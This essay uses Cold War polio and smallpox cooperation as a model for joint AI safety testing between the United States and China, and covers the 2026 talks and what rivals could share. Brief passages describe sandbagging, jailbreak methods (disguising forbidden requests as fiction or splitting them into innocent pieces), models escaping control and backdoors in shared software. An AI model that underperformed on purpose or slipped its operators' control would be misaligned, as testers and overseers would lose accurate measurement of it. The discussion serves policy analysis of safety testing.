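# Cold War Medical Cooperation as a Model for Joint AI Safety Testing Between Rival States

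## Rival blocs, shared vaccines and the testing of AI models

In 1959, Soviet health workers gave about 15 million people, most of them children, an experimental polio vaccine that the American virologist Albert Sabin had developed. The Cold War between the American-led and Soviet-led blocs was then in its second decade, and each side was threatening the other with nuclear weapons. The US Department of Defense had warned, according to the Science History Institute, that the Soviets could turn Sabin's virus samples into biological weapons, but the State Department let him send them. This history bears on whether the United States and China could test AI models for safety together while each treats the other as a military rival.

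The contacts began before any agreement covered them. In January 1956 three Soviet virologists, Mikhail Chumakov, Marina Voroshilova and Anatoli Smorodintsev, toured American laboratories and met Sabin, who spent that June in the Soviet Union. In January 1958 the two governments signed a general exchange agreement with a section on health. That May Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed at an international meeting in Minneapolis that the world eradicate smallpox. The mass polio vaccinations followed in 1959 and 1960; the Soviet report *Some results of the work on mass immunization in the Soviet Union* (1961) gives totals of 15.2 million people vaccinated in the first year and about 77.5 million in the second. The smallpox programme did little until 1967, when an intensified campaign began with much of the money coming from the United States and most of the vaccine from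 the Soviet Union, according to *A Pox on Your Narrative* (Manela, 2010). In May 1972 the two governments signed a separate agreement on medical science and public health, which started with cancer, heart disease and environmental health, according to Becker Medical Library's *Comrades in Science?*. Smallpox stopped spreading in 1977, and officials signed the declaration of its eradication on 8 May 1980 (Genève internationale, *8 May 1980*).

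Formal agreements tended to lag behind the scientific work. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the exchange agreement did not mention joint studies of polio until a renewal in November 1959. Mass vaccination was well under way by then.

### Two polio vaccines and the need for a field trial

Polio is a viral disease that spreads through contact with faeces. The virus enters by the mouth and multiplies in the gut. In a minority of cases it then attacks the nervous system, which can cause paralysis or death.

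Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, made his polio vaccine by killing the virus with formalin. The immune system still recognises the injected virus and produces antibodies against it. But if any virus survives the formalin, the vaccine can cause polio. In 1955 a faulty batch from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, gave almost 200 Americans paralytic polio.

Sabin's live polio vaccine, swallowed on a sugar cube or from a spoon, contains weakened poliovirus that still multiplies in the body. According to Scientific American's *Revealed*, Sabin expected it to give lifelong immunity at low cost and without needles. He also expected it to protect some people who never received a dose, because vaccinated children pass the weakened virus on to those around them. But a live vaccine is also more worrying to test, because the virus can change as it multiplies, and a weakened strain may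 become harmful again. That had happened in Belfast in 1956 with a strain from one of Sabin's competitors.

Sabin had tried his vaccine on hundreds of volunteers, including federal prisoners in Ohio, his wife and his two daughters. He still needed a field trial, which tests a vaccine or drug on people in their ordinary surroundings, usually in large numbers. Detecting rare harms takes many people. If a vaccine harms a fraction *p* of those who take it, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* people is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. Seeing no harm among 300 volunteers therefore rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a risk greater than 1 in 100. Ruling out a risk of one in a million takes about three million people. Measuring protection also takes large numbers, because polio paralysed few children even in a bad year, and the trial has to run through a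 season when the virus is circulating.

Salk had found his numbers at home. His trial of 1954 enrolled nearly two million American schoolchildren, and for a large part of them chance decided who got the vaccine and who got a dummy injection, with neither families nor doctors knowing which. *Fool’s-gold science*, a recent article on how vaccines have earned their approval, puts the protection at 80 to 90 per cent. This success shut Sabin out, because the United States soon had too few unvaccinated children left for a second trial of that size. The Soviet Union had a rising number of polio cases and tens of millions of children whom no vaccine had reached. (It also ran its trials without placebos or control groups, a choice that Western critics would hold against the results.)

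### What the World Health Organization could require

The smallpox proposal went to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, which has limited power over its member states. Its constitution (1946) allows it to strengthen a country's health services only when the government asks. Its governing assembly of member states can adopt a treaty by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty binds a state only once that state accepts it. A state that does not accept within eighteen months only has to explain its reasons to the organisation.

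The closest the World Health Assembly can come to giving its members an order is to adopt a regulation. It can do this in five technical fields, including quarantine and the safety, purity and potency of vaccines in international trade, and a regulation binds every member that does not reject it in time. On other health matters, the assembly can make recommendations.

The World Health Assembly recommended smallpox eradication but did not require it. Fenner, Henderson, Arita and colleagues (1988), in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, reprint its resolutions of 1958 and 1959. The 1959 resolution, passed unanimously, urged countries that still had smallpox to organise eradication programmes "as soon as possible". Its operative paragraphs set no timetable and do not mention reporting cases. Yet eradication means ending all natural transmission of a disease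 everywhere, so that routine vaccination can stop. One unwilling country could have prevented that. It could also have blocked certification, the formal finding by outside experts that a country or the world is free of a disease, because the experts need each government's permission to investigate.

The WHO could not make its members take part. The Soviet Union walked out in 1948 and stayed away until 1957. Manela notes that the WHO replied that its constitution had no provision for leaving, and continued to count the Soviet Union as a member. But the WHO did hold a yearly meeting, which both superpowers attended from 1958, and its constitution forbids its staff to take instructions from any government.

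### How people test AI models

The AI models at issue are programs trained on very large amounts of text and other data. Their developers choose the data and the training method but do not program each ability individually. As with a vaccine, they learn much of what a model does by testing it.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, scored by a fixed method. The tester picks a set of tasks, such as exercises in breaking into a computer network, and fixes the wording of the instructions, the software tools the model may use, and the number of attempts. The tester then scores the model's output against an answer key or has experts grade it. Some evaluations measure people instead, such as "uplift" studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help.

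A model's test score depends heavily on how hard the tester works to draw the ability out. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) points out that merely telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance significantly on many tasks. A low score may therefore reflect a weak model or too little effort by the tester. It may also reflect sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance, which has no counterpart in vaccine trials.

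Red-teaming is a less orderly method in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. A tester might disguise a forbidden request as fiction, or break it into innocent-looking pieces, and record which attempts succeed. Failing to find any weaknesses is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Companies do much of this testing on their own models and have the fullest access to them. AI safety institutes, some of which now use other names, are government bodies that test advanced AI models. They operate in Britain, the United States, Singapore and elsewhere, and work together in a group that began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Independent testers, mostly research groups and specialist firms, depend on the companies' goodwill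 for access, except with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and test.

A joint test is an evaluation or red-teaming exercise that two or more parties plan, run or check together. Friendly governments already run such tests. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together in 2024, and the International Network ran a pilot exercise on two software platforms built by its members, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Such platforms are part of evaluation infrastructure, the shared tasks, software, computers, staff and rules used to run evaluations. As of early 2025, Bucknall and colleagues could cite much less cooperation between Washington and Beijing: an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and an agreement that November to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Researchers were cooperating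 far more than their governments were, and American and Chinese scientists collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, including on AI safety.

Bucknall and colleagues draw on earlier technologies to identify several motives for rivals to go further, and most of them apply to AI. Some dangers cross borders, so a model built in one country can do damage in the other, whoever builds or misuses it. A government may also be better off if its rival is more careful. In the early 1960s, for example, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised firing of nuclear weapons. Rivals also want fewer surprises, and a state that understands how its rival's models were measured has less reason to assume the worst about them.

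### The argument from history

Arguments from the vaccine record to new cooperation are not new. Hotez (2014), in *Vaccine Diplomacy*, coined a narrow sense of "vaccine science diplomacy" for the joint development of vaccines by scientists whose countries may be openly hostile, and counted the Cold War as its golden age. Hotez (2017), in *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy*, then proposed that Americans and Russians repeat the feat against neglected tropical diseases. That is a short step, from vaccines to vaccines. The step to AI is longer, and it needs its premises written out:

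1. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested biological products that could have done serious harm.
2. They could do this because certain conditions held: a shared threat, material that they could safely share, results that each side could check, and gain at home for both governments.
3. Enough of those conditions hold for AI models.
4. So joint AI testing between rivals can work.

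The historical claim is true, though "jointly" here means that the two sides divided the work. Sabin supplied virus strains and advice, and Soviet institutes made the vaccine, gave it and counted the cases. This meets the definition of a joint test, although the two sides did not share a laboratory. The smallpox campaign mostly delivered a vaccine that doctors had trusted for more than a century, rather than testing one, so its lessons concern quality control and certification more than trials.

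A shared threat is one that harms both populations however their rivalry goes, as smallpox did. The Soviet Union had eliminated domestic smallpox by 1936 but still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957, because travellers kept bringing the disease in from Afghanistan and Iran. The United States no longer had smallpox but was still spending $15 million to $20 million a year on vaccination against it. For AI, the most likely shared threats are criminals or terrorists using a capable model, and models that escape their operators' control.

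A state can safely share material with a rival if it is of little use to the rival outside the test. In AI testing, the material may be test questions, methods for drawing out a model's abilities, or access to the model itself. Each could leak something valuable, and access also risks distillation, in which the rival trains its own model on the shared model's outputs to copy its abilities.

Checking requires mutual verification, which lets each side test the other's results without having to trust it. Verification was weak in the polio trials, and Sabin complained that the usual Western reaction to Soviet data was "you can't trust anything those people do."

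Gain at home means both what a government wins with its own public and officials and political cover, the reasons and authority that let officials and scientists work with a rival without being punished for it. Eisenhower (1958) provided some of that cover when he said in *Statement by the President on the Agreement With the Soviet Union* that he was "gratified" by the exchange agreement.

*Smallpox Eradication*, an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS, stresses each superpower's own interest but also credits the WHO's role as facilitator and the relative independence of the health experts. Both surely helped, and one could add them to the list of conditions. But Sabin and Chumakov began working together in 1956, when the Soviet Union was still boycotting the WHO, so a neutral host looks more like a way to meet the conditions than a condition itself.

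It is harder to tell whether the conditions explain the cooperation, because people tend to remember and write up successes. Smallpox allows one comparison, between 1959 and 1965. In 1959 the threat was real for both countries, the vaccine was safe to share, and its effects were visible. The American delegation nonetheless stayed silent during the debate, and the programme was starved of funds. According to Manela, Washington's interests had changed by 1965: the malaria campaign it had backed instead was failing, the war in Vietnam was damaging its reputation in poorer countries, and President Lyndon Johnson wanted an inexpensive way to show goodwill. The virus and the vaccine had changed little. This suggests that cooperation probably required a gain at home. But the argument needs something close to a stronger claim, that the four conditions together are sufficient.

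The premise about AI is the most open to challenge. Sabin and Chumakov were testing a vaccine against a danger that neither side had created. In an AI test, the model is both the possible danger and the product over which the two states are competing. Bucknall and colleagues accordingly judge that rivals would find it harder to cooperate on evaluations and shared infrastructure than on verification research or common protocols, though they do not advise against trying. They suggest keeping to less sensitive subjects, such as a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, but the shared threat is weakest on these subjects. A test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon would matter far more to both governments, but they would be least willing to show each other the questions and methods used in that kind of test.

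## Getting permission at home

Scientists who want to run a test with a rival state first need permission from their own government. In the polio work, the scientists needed permission to travel, Sabin needed it to send virus strains abroad, and Soviet doctors needed it to give an unlicensed vaccine to millions of children. Different people granted these permissions for different reasons, and at least one of them apparently put nothing in writing.

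### Polio

Both governments quietly approved the visits of 1956, and both watched them. The Soviet virologists had to cross the United States by rail rather than air, according to Scientific American, and the Americans were convinced that at least one "doctor" travelling with them worked for the KGB, the Soviet security service. Before Sabin flew to the Soviet Union that June, the State Department authorised his trip and the FBI vetted him. Soviet and American agents followed his movements and recorded his public remarks, but he later said this had not bothered him.

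The surveillance may have helped, because an official who approves a visit and has the visitor followed can defend himself if anyone later accuses him of carelessness.

Salk was also invited but stayed at home. His son told the historian David Oshinsky that Salk's wife had had enough of his absences. Oshinsky also suggests that Salk may have feared how a Soviet trip would look, because as a young man he had publicly supported left-wing causes and attracted the FBI's attention. According to Scientific American, it is more likely that he simply had little to gain. If fear did play a part, official permission was not enough to remove it, and a scientist with an awkward past had good reason not to ask for it.

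The Soviet government's gain from these contacts is easier to see. Under Stalin, the authorities denied for years that polio was a problem. After he died in 1953, the rising number of cases alarmed his successors, who told Soviet researchers to look abroad for help. The American government had less at stake. It already had Salk's vaccine, no American child would take part in a Soviet trial, and a failure would have embarrassed Moscow more than Washington. That may be why the State Department could release the virus strains despite the Defense Department's warning about weapons.

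William Lacy, Eisenhower's special assistant for East–West exchanges, and Georgy Zarubin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, signed the Lacy–Zarubin exchange agreement in January 1958, two years after the first visits. Because it covered films, students, athletes and exhibitions as well as medicine, a doctor's trip became one item in a policy that the president had publicly welcomed, and nobody had to defend it on its own. The agreement ran for two years at a time, which let the two governments add joint polio studies when they renewed it.

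Authorising the mass trial was a Soviet decision, not part of the agreement. Chumakov's son Konstantin, also a vaccine scientist, tells how his father got permission. The health ministry turned Chumakov down because Salk's vaccine worked and it saw no reason to test another. Chumakov then used one of the red telephones reserved for the most powerful people in the Kremlin, though he was not one of them, to call Anastas Mikoyan, the Politburo member responsible for public health. The Politburo was a small group of party leaders who could overrule any ministry. Mikoyan asked whether the vaccine was good and safe. Chumakov said he was absolutely sure, and Mikoyan told him to go ahead.

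The evidence for this call is weak. Konstantin Chumakov told Scientific American what he had heard from his father, and he is not sure that his father ever told Sabin. People who knew the men find the story believable, but the permission was verbal, so there is no document to check. The story also flatters the person who tells it. The resistance is better documented, because the elder Chumakov complained to Sabin in a 1958 letter about the "intrigues" of "cowards", whom he named.

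If the story is accurate, the ministry's objection was ordinary bureaucracy and had little to do with the vaccine's American origin. Mikoyan took a specialist's word on a question he could not judge himself. Chumakov then had Mikoyan's protection but no permit, so if Mikoyan had fallen from power, Chumakov would have had nothing to show the health minister.

### Smallpox

Zhdanov's proposal of May 1958 followed a change in Soviet policy. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, wanted "peaceful coexistence" with the West, and the return to the WHO was part of that policy. To make the proposal easier for his hosts to accept, Zhdanov opened with Thomas Jefferson's letter telling Edward Jenner, the discoverer of the vaccine, that future nations would know smallpox only from history. He argued that a joint campaign would cost less than vaccinating at home forever, and the Soviet Union promised 25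 million doses of vaccine a year.

The American delegation still had a reason to dislike Zhdanov's proposal. The WHO had been committed to eradicating malaria since 1955. The United States paid for most of that campaign, and the Soviet Union had no role in it. Soviet officials saw it as a bid for influence in poorer countries, and Manela thinks they had good reason to. He reads Zhdanov's proposal as an attempt to take the initiative from Washington. An American briefing paper of September 1959 recommended welcoming Soviet support for the malaria work instead.

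The assembly had voted unanimously for the smallpox programme, but the programme had little money and few staff. Its yearly budget was between $100,000 and $200,000, and it employed one medical officer in Geneva and four people in the field. The Soviet delegates complained every year.

By the early 1960s the malaria campaign was in trouble because mosquitoes were becoming resistant to the insecticide DDT. American health experts began to see smallpox as a better target. It had no insect or animal carrier, almost everyone who caught it showed symptoms, and doctors had a vaccine with a long record. In 1962 James Watt, who ran the international office of the US Public Health Service, asked colleagues which disease the country should try to eradicate, and several named smallpox. One wrote that it would be "a salutary thing to prove just once" that people could eradicate a disease on purpose.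 The experts therefore had a proposal ready before the White House wanted one.

Two observances in 1965 contributed a good deal to President Johnson's decision to support smallpox eradication. The WHO had chosen smallpox as its theme for World Health Day that April, and an official at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare suggested that the president mark the day by supporting eradication. The White House issued the department's draft with minor changes. The United Nations had declared 1965 International Cooperation Year, and Johnson had asked Harlan Cleveland, an assistant secretary of state, to plan the American part in it. On 18 May, while the World Health Assembly was meeting in Geneva, Johnson announced that the United States would work with other countries to end smallpox by 1975.

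The announcement promised no money, but officials from newly independent countries treated it as a commitment. Paul Lambin, the health minister of Upper Volta (now Burkina Faso), raised it with the American aid agency in Washington that summer, and requests like his persuaded the agency that there was demand. Later that year Johnson approved new international health programmes, including one for smallpox.

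*A Healthy Dose of Realism* (Smith, 2020) traces the same decision to a proposal by Donald Henderson, an officer at the Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American disease-control agency. Henderson wanted to get rid of an underfunded measles programme in West Africa, so he proposed enlarging it enormously and extending it to smallpox, expecting a refusal. White House staff seized on the plan after Johnson's announcement, and Johnson agreed to it.

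Manela shows that American officials justified this inexpensive gesture of goodwill differently to different audiences. Johnson presented the campaign to the world as a way of rising above the Cold War. At home, one official defended such health programmes by arguing that "the best breeding place for Communism is disease and poverty." Supporters of international cooperation and anti-communists could therefore back the same programme for different reasons.

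The WHO's director-general, Marcolino Candau, was harder to persuade. He was a Brazilian malaria specialist who had built his career on the kind of campaign that was now failing, and he feared that a second failure would discredit the organisation, perhaps fatally. Many experts then believed that eradicating smallpox would mean vaccinating nearly everyone on earth. But Candau could not ignore a goal that both superpowers supported. In 1966 he asked the assembly for $2.4 million for smallpox, in a budget 16 per cent larger than the previous year's. When the rich countries protested, he offered to cut the smallpox money. The poorer countries voted for the full sum, and the budget passed by the narrowest margin in the WHO's history.

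Smith believes that Candau was trying to stop the campaign by asking for too much. Manela thinks he was bargaining, and letting Washington know that it would have to pay for what it wanted. Both interpretations fit the record, and in either case Candau wanted an American to run the programme. According to Smith, he wanted this so that people would blame the United States if the campaign failed, which gave him political cover. Henderson got the job, and the American government went on paying his salary. The WHO could take the credit that neither superpower would have given the other.

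### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing held only one official dialogue on AI before 2026, in Geneva in May 2024, and two years then passed without another. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* found no concrete cooperation in what the two sides published after the Geneva meeting.

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. The state news agency Xinhua reported the announcement in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A White House fact sheet from 17 May, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), had recorded a wider agreement to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Chinese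 officials have since described the AI talks as part of that relationship.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng began the talks in New York on 20 September. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's *Bessent* (2026). The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, and the next day Beijing had still not said whether it accepted the proposal, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue held under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

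Xi then made a state visit to the United States, at the end of which both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts side by side. They agree in substance on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with another round due in November, and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These commitments have a firmer basis than anything else on AI in the 2026 record, because each government stated them in its own words.

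Even here, the American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Chinese state media kept writing "artificial intelligence", for example in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

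Arrangements for the November round were slow to appear. On 8 October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Spokesperson Mao Ning referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* from the financial news service 华尔街见闻.

Testing first came up publicly on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that the United States expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was one side's expectation, in prepared remarks to an American audience. It was also modest, because two governments can tell each other how they test models without testing any together or sharing results.

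Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), they agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump listed "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account does not mention testing. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI and warned that rules could hamper innovation. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open.

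The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua reported Xi's general remark about human control, but no agreement on military decisions. Bessent may well be right, but a negotiator who cited the agreement to a Chinese official would be citing an American interview.

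It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent said before the Shenzhen summit that it would advance the dialogue, but neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor AsiaOne's report of his interview mentions a separate session. Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to AsiaOne, the issues left for that meeting include tariff cuts and the future of a tariff truce.

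### The arguments in Washington and Beijing

Bessent begins his public case for the talks with shared threats. He told reporters in September that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency", and in November he spoke of preventing a misunderstanding between two different systems. The American case against cooperation comes partly from President Trump. Sedensky reports that Trump has resisted calls to slow AI development because he thinks a slowdown would help China catch up, and The Straits Times reports that he was reluctant to add safeguards that might cause the United States to lose its leadership.

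Bessent reconciles the two positions by arguing that the talks are possible because the United States leads, and that it should stay ahead. On CNBC he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks. Ten days earlier, he had spoken of building "a constructive relationship" to an audience focused on relations with China. Johnson's officials similarly gave internationalists one justification and anti-communists another. Using different justifications need not be dishonest, and a policy may need both to survive in a divided capital, but the Chinese can also hear what Bessent says on CNBC.

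Others think that a race rules out such cooperation, because each side cares about the gap between them as well as its own progress. The leader fears that a joint test will teach the follower something, while the follower fears that any rule agreed now will keep it in second place. Neither can easily tell a sincere precaution from a trick. Events in 2026 lend this view some support. The negotiators left chips out, and Trump turned down global rules. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

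Yet the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel during the AI race. The superpowers likewise cooperated on smallpox during a nuclear arms race, while the Soviet Union was secretly developing the virus as a weapon. Calling cooperation impossible is therefore too strong. The AI race seems to limit what the two governments will discuss. They have found it easiest to agree to warn each other after something has gone wrong, which reveals very little about how either side builds its models.

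If the American lead makes talks possible, as Bessent argues, they should stop when the gap closes, which is when both sides might need them most. Chinese officials also can't easily defend at home a dialogue that rests on Chinese inferiority. The Cold War record doesn't show that one side has to be ahead. With polio, the Americans had the better vaccine and the Soviets had the unvaccinated children. With smallpox, the Soviets made the proposal and could produce the vaccine in bulk, while the Americans had money and influence in the WHO. Each side needed something the other had, which explains the cooperation better than a lead does.

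Chinese officials present the talks as a meeting of equals. In May, Guo called the two countries "two leading AI powers". In September, he said the dialogue was integral to a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Beijing also objects to being left out. On 16 November, a reporter asked Mao about an AI declaration that the United States had reportedly signed with nine other countries. She replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles (business news outlet 第一财经, *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理*, 2026).

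Chinese scholars have been more specific. Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, and finds it remarkable that the two powers went more than two years without official talks. Tsinghua specialists have suggested narrow subjects such as technical exchanges on safety evaluation, and joint or parallel exercises. Encouragingly, this is close to what Bessent said he expected. But these proposals do not commit any ministry, and official statements have stayed general.

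One can infer from these statements that Beijing gains recognition as an equal and a say in the rules before the United States and its allies settle them. A joint test could offer both. But Beijing has tied the AI dialogue to its whole relationship with the United States. Xi also raised Taiwan at Shenzhen, and a crisis over Taiwan could end the AI talks even if they were going well.

### Whether a leader has to gain

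Polio is a counterexample to the idea, suggested by Johnson's story, that a project between rivals needs a leader who benefits from it personally. Neither Eisenhower nor Khrushchev had much to gain from the visits of 1956, which took place quietly and were watched by security officers. Mikoyan, if he did give permission, risked sharing the blame for any accident among millions of children and could expect little fame if the vaccine worked.

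Johnson's interest in the smallpox campaign explains why the United States joined in 1965 better than it explains why the programme lasted. Manela finds that neither the White House nor the Kremlin took a sustained interest in the campaign after approving it. He thinks this helped because it gave health officials more freedom to act. For example, David Sencer, the director of the CDC, could move staff and money to Bangladesh with few questions asked.

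A safer claim is that the leader must not object, someone senior must have a reason to agree, and specialists must have a proposal ready when an opportunity arises. In 1965 the opportunity was a health day and a United Nations anniversary. In 2026 it could be a summit like the three Trump and Xi have already held.

The quieter route will be much harder with AI. A vaccine trip in 1956 was too minor to get a president's attention, whereas Trump has renamed AI and his Treasury Secretary handles the talks. No laboratory could run a test with a Chinese counterpart on the basis of a telephone call and expect it to go unnoticed. The two leaders' interest therefore matters more than it did for polio.

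But a leader can benefit from the announcement alone. Trump and Xi have already received credit for a dialogue and an incident channel, whether or not their engineers ever meet. Similarly, every government voted for the 1959 smallpox resolution, but hardly anyone paid for it for six years. To avoid this, an organiser could ask for a small result that officials have to report at the next summit, such as one completed exchange of test methods.

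### What to have in writing before scientists meet

The September texts leave most practical questions open. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), published two days before the Shenzhen summit, reports that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the think tank IAPS, draws on earlier American–Chinese dialogues and concludes that they can last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides find them useful. It proposes starting with shared definitions and a procedure for notifying the other side.

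A joint test needs more than this, because it involves particular people and particular models. The Lacy–Zarubin agreement offers a convenient form: a general agreement for a short period, to which the governments can add projects at each renewal. Under an agreement of this kind, a negotiator should try to get the following on paper:

1. The office on each side that authorises the test, with the written consent of every other agency that could stop it. Bessent's approval would not be enough in Washington, where the Commerce Department controls chip exports and Bessent himself has spoken of differences with its secretary. In Beijing, the commerce ministry has described the dialogue as part of its trade consultations, while the foreign ministry refers questions elsewhere.
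2. The names of the scientists, the subjects they may discuss, and what they must report to their security services. Each government should also promise not to punish them for contact that it has approved. Without that promise the people with most to lose may stay away, as Salk perhaps did.
3. Definitions of "advanced model", "evaluation" and "incident" in both languages. One government writes "super intelligence" and the other "artificial intelligence", and they should settle before the test whether both terms cover the same systems.
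4. A list of what is excluded. Leaving out chip controls made the September talks easier, and a written exclusion would keep someone from bringing them back in halfway through.
5. Dates that hold even if the tariff talks fail. The AI dialogue grew out of trade consultations, and without such a clause a quarrel over tariffs could cancel a test that has nothing to do with them.
6. Money and staff for a stated period. Johnson's announcement of May 1965 contained neither. The Soviet health official Dmitry Venediktov could promise Henderson vaccine for only one year at a time, but he explained how Soviet production quotas worked and why the supply would probably continue. A short promise of this kind is worth having if the other side can see what it rests on.
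7. The wording of the public announcement, including what both governments will say if the test fails or finds a serious fault in one side's model. Candau worried about this before the smallpox campaign began, and arranged matters so that the blame would fall elsewhere. Two rivals testing each other's models will not have a third party to blame unless they appoint one.

Few negotiators will get all seven items. The 1956 visits had little more than official approval and a list of approved travellers, and that was enough for Sabin and Chumakov to meet and compare their work. A first meeting about test methods could probably go ahead on the same basis. The other items become much harder to do without once one side plans to run the other's model.

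## Deciding what to test together and what to hand over

Once their governments let them meet, scientists from rival states have to agree on what to study and what each side will hand over. Sabin gave Soviet virologists almost everything he had on his vaccine. An AI company is unlikely to share that much with a competitor, let alone a rival state, so a joint AI test needs a subject that requires less sharing.

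### What Sabin sent and what he got back

After touring American laboratories in 1956, Chumakov asked Sabin for the live polio vaccine, to test and produce it. Sabin sent virus strains and the information Chumakov needed to make the vaccine in his own laboratory. The strains were enough for 300,000 vaccinations, according to TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain*, a popular account that draws partly on Wikipedia.

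The information probably mattered more than the doses. A live virus multiplies, so a laboratory that knows how to grow a strain without altering it can turn a small sample into as much vaccine as it wants. The 300,000 doses were also too few to reliably reveal the vaccine's rarest harm. Orsini and Martini (2022), in *Albert Bruce Sabin*, put the chance of the weakened virus mutating back and causing paralysis at about 1 in 750,000. At that rate, there is about a two-in-three chance that 300,000 vaccinations would produce no such case.

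Sabin also gave up any income from the vaccine. He refused when people urged him to patent it, calling the vaccine "my gift to all the world's children." Chumakov therefore didn't have to negotiate a licence or pay royalties, and he later exported the vaccine to more than 60 countries.

Sabin's strains had little military value, because the Soviet Union was in the middle of a polio epidemic and already had far more harmful wild polioviruses. The Defense Department's warning about weapons makes more sense applied to the production method, since a laboratory that can grow one virus in bulk has learned something about growing others. But the Americans lost nothing if Soviet children stopped getting polio, and Sabin badly needed the trial. According to Orsini and Martini, the American government would not agree to large field tests because people still remembered the Cutter accident and so much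 money was at stake.

Soviet virologists could also check the strains they received by growing them, injecting them into monkeys and looking for damage to the nervous system, as Sabin had done with 10,000 monkeys and 160 chimpanzees. This mattered because some people in Moscow distrusted the gift and asked why the Americans would give away a vaccine they had not approved for their own children. The most hostile suspected a plot to kill Soviet children. People planning a joint test tend to worry about what their own side will lose, but they should also expect the other side to wonder why it is getting something for nothing.

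In return, the Soviet side sent results. American health authorities trusted the Soviet work enough to license the vaccine in 1961 without further trials at home, according to TheArticle. But Sabin sent his strains first and waited years for the results, and he could not have recovered the strains if the results never came. He could take that risk because the strains were his to give and he was not trying to make money from them. The same risk would be harder for an AI company to take, because it has shareholders and its model is the product it sells.

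### What different kinds of cooperation give away

Bucknall and colleagues suggest a way to judge a project before it starts. They list four risks, which an organiser can turn into questions:

1. Would the work make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways?
2. Would it help the rival catch up or pull ahead?
3. Would it expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weak points in a country's power or telephone networks?
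4. Would it give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

Sabin's Soviet critics were in effect asking the last of these questions. The first two hardly arose with polio, since a better vaccine threatened nobody, but they arise with AI even when everyone's purpose is safety. For example, a standard technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback has people rate a model's answers, then trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. This makes models safer but also makes them better products.

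Bucknall and colleagues then apply the four risks to four kinds of work. Verification research develops ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power its developer used to train it. It can reveal very little if the parties agree beforehand on exactly which claim they are checking. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The aircraft carried only certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the country being observed could inspect them before takeoff. But an inspector who counts chips in a data centre also sees its locks and cameras, and a partner who helps design a checking method could build in a way to cheat it. The proposed remedy for cheating is to develop the method in public and pay people who find flaws.

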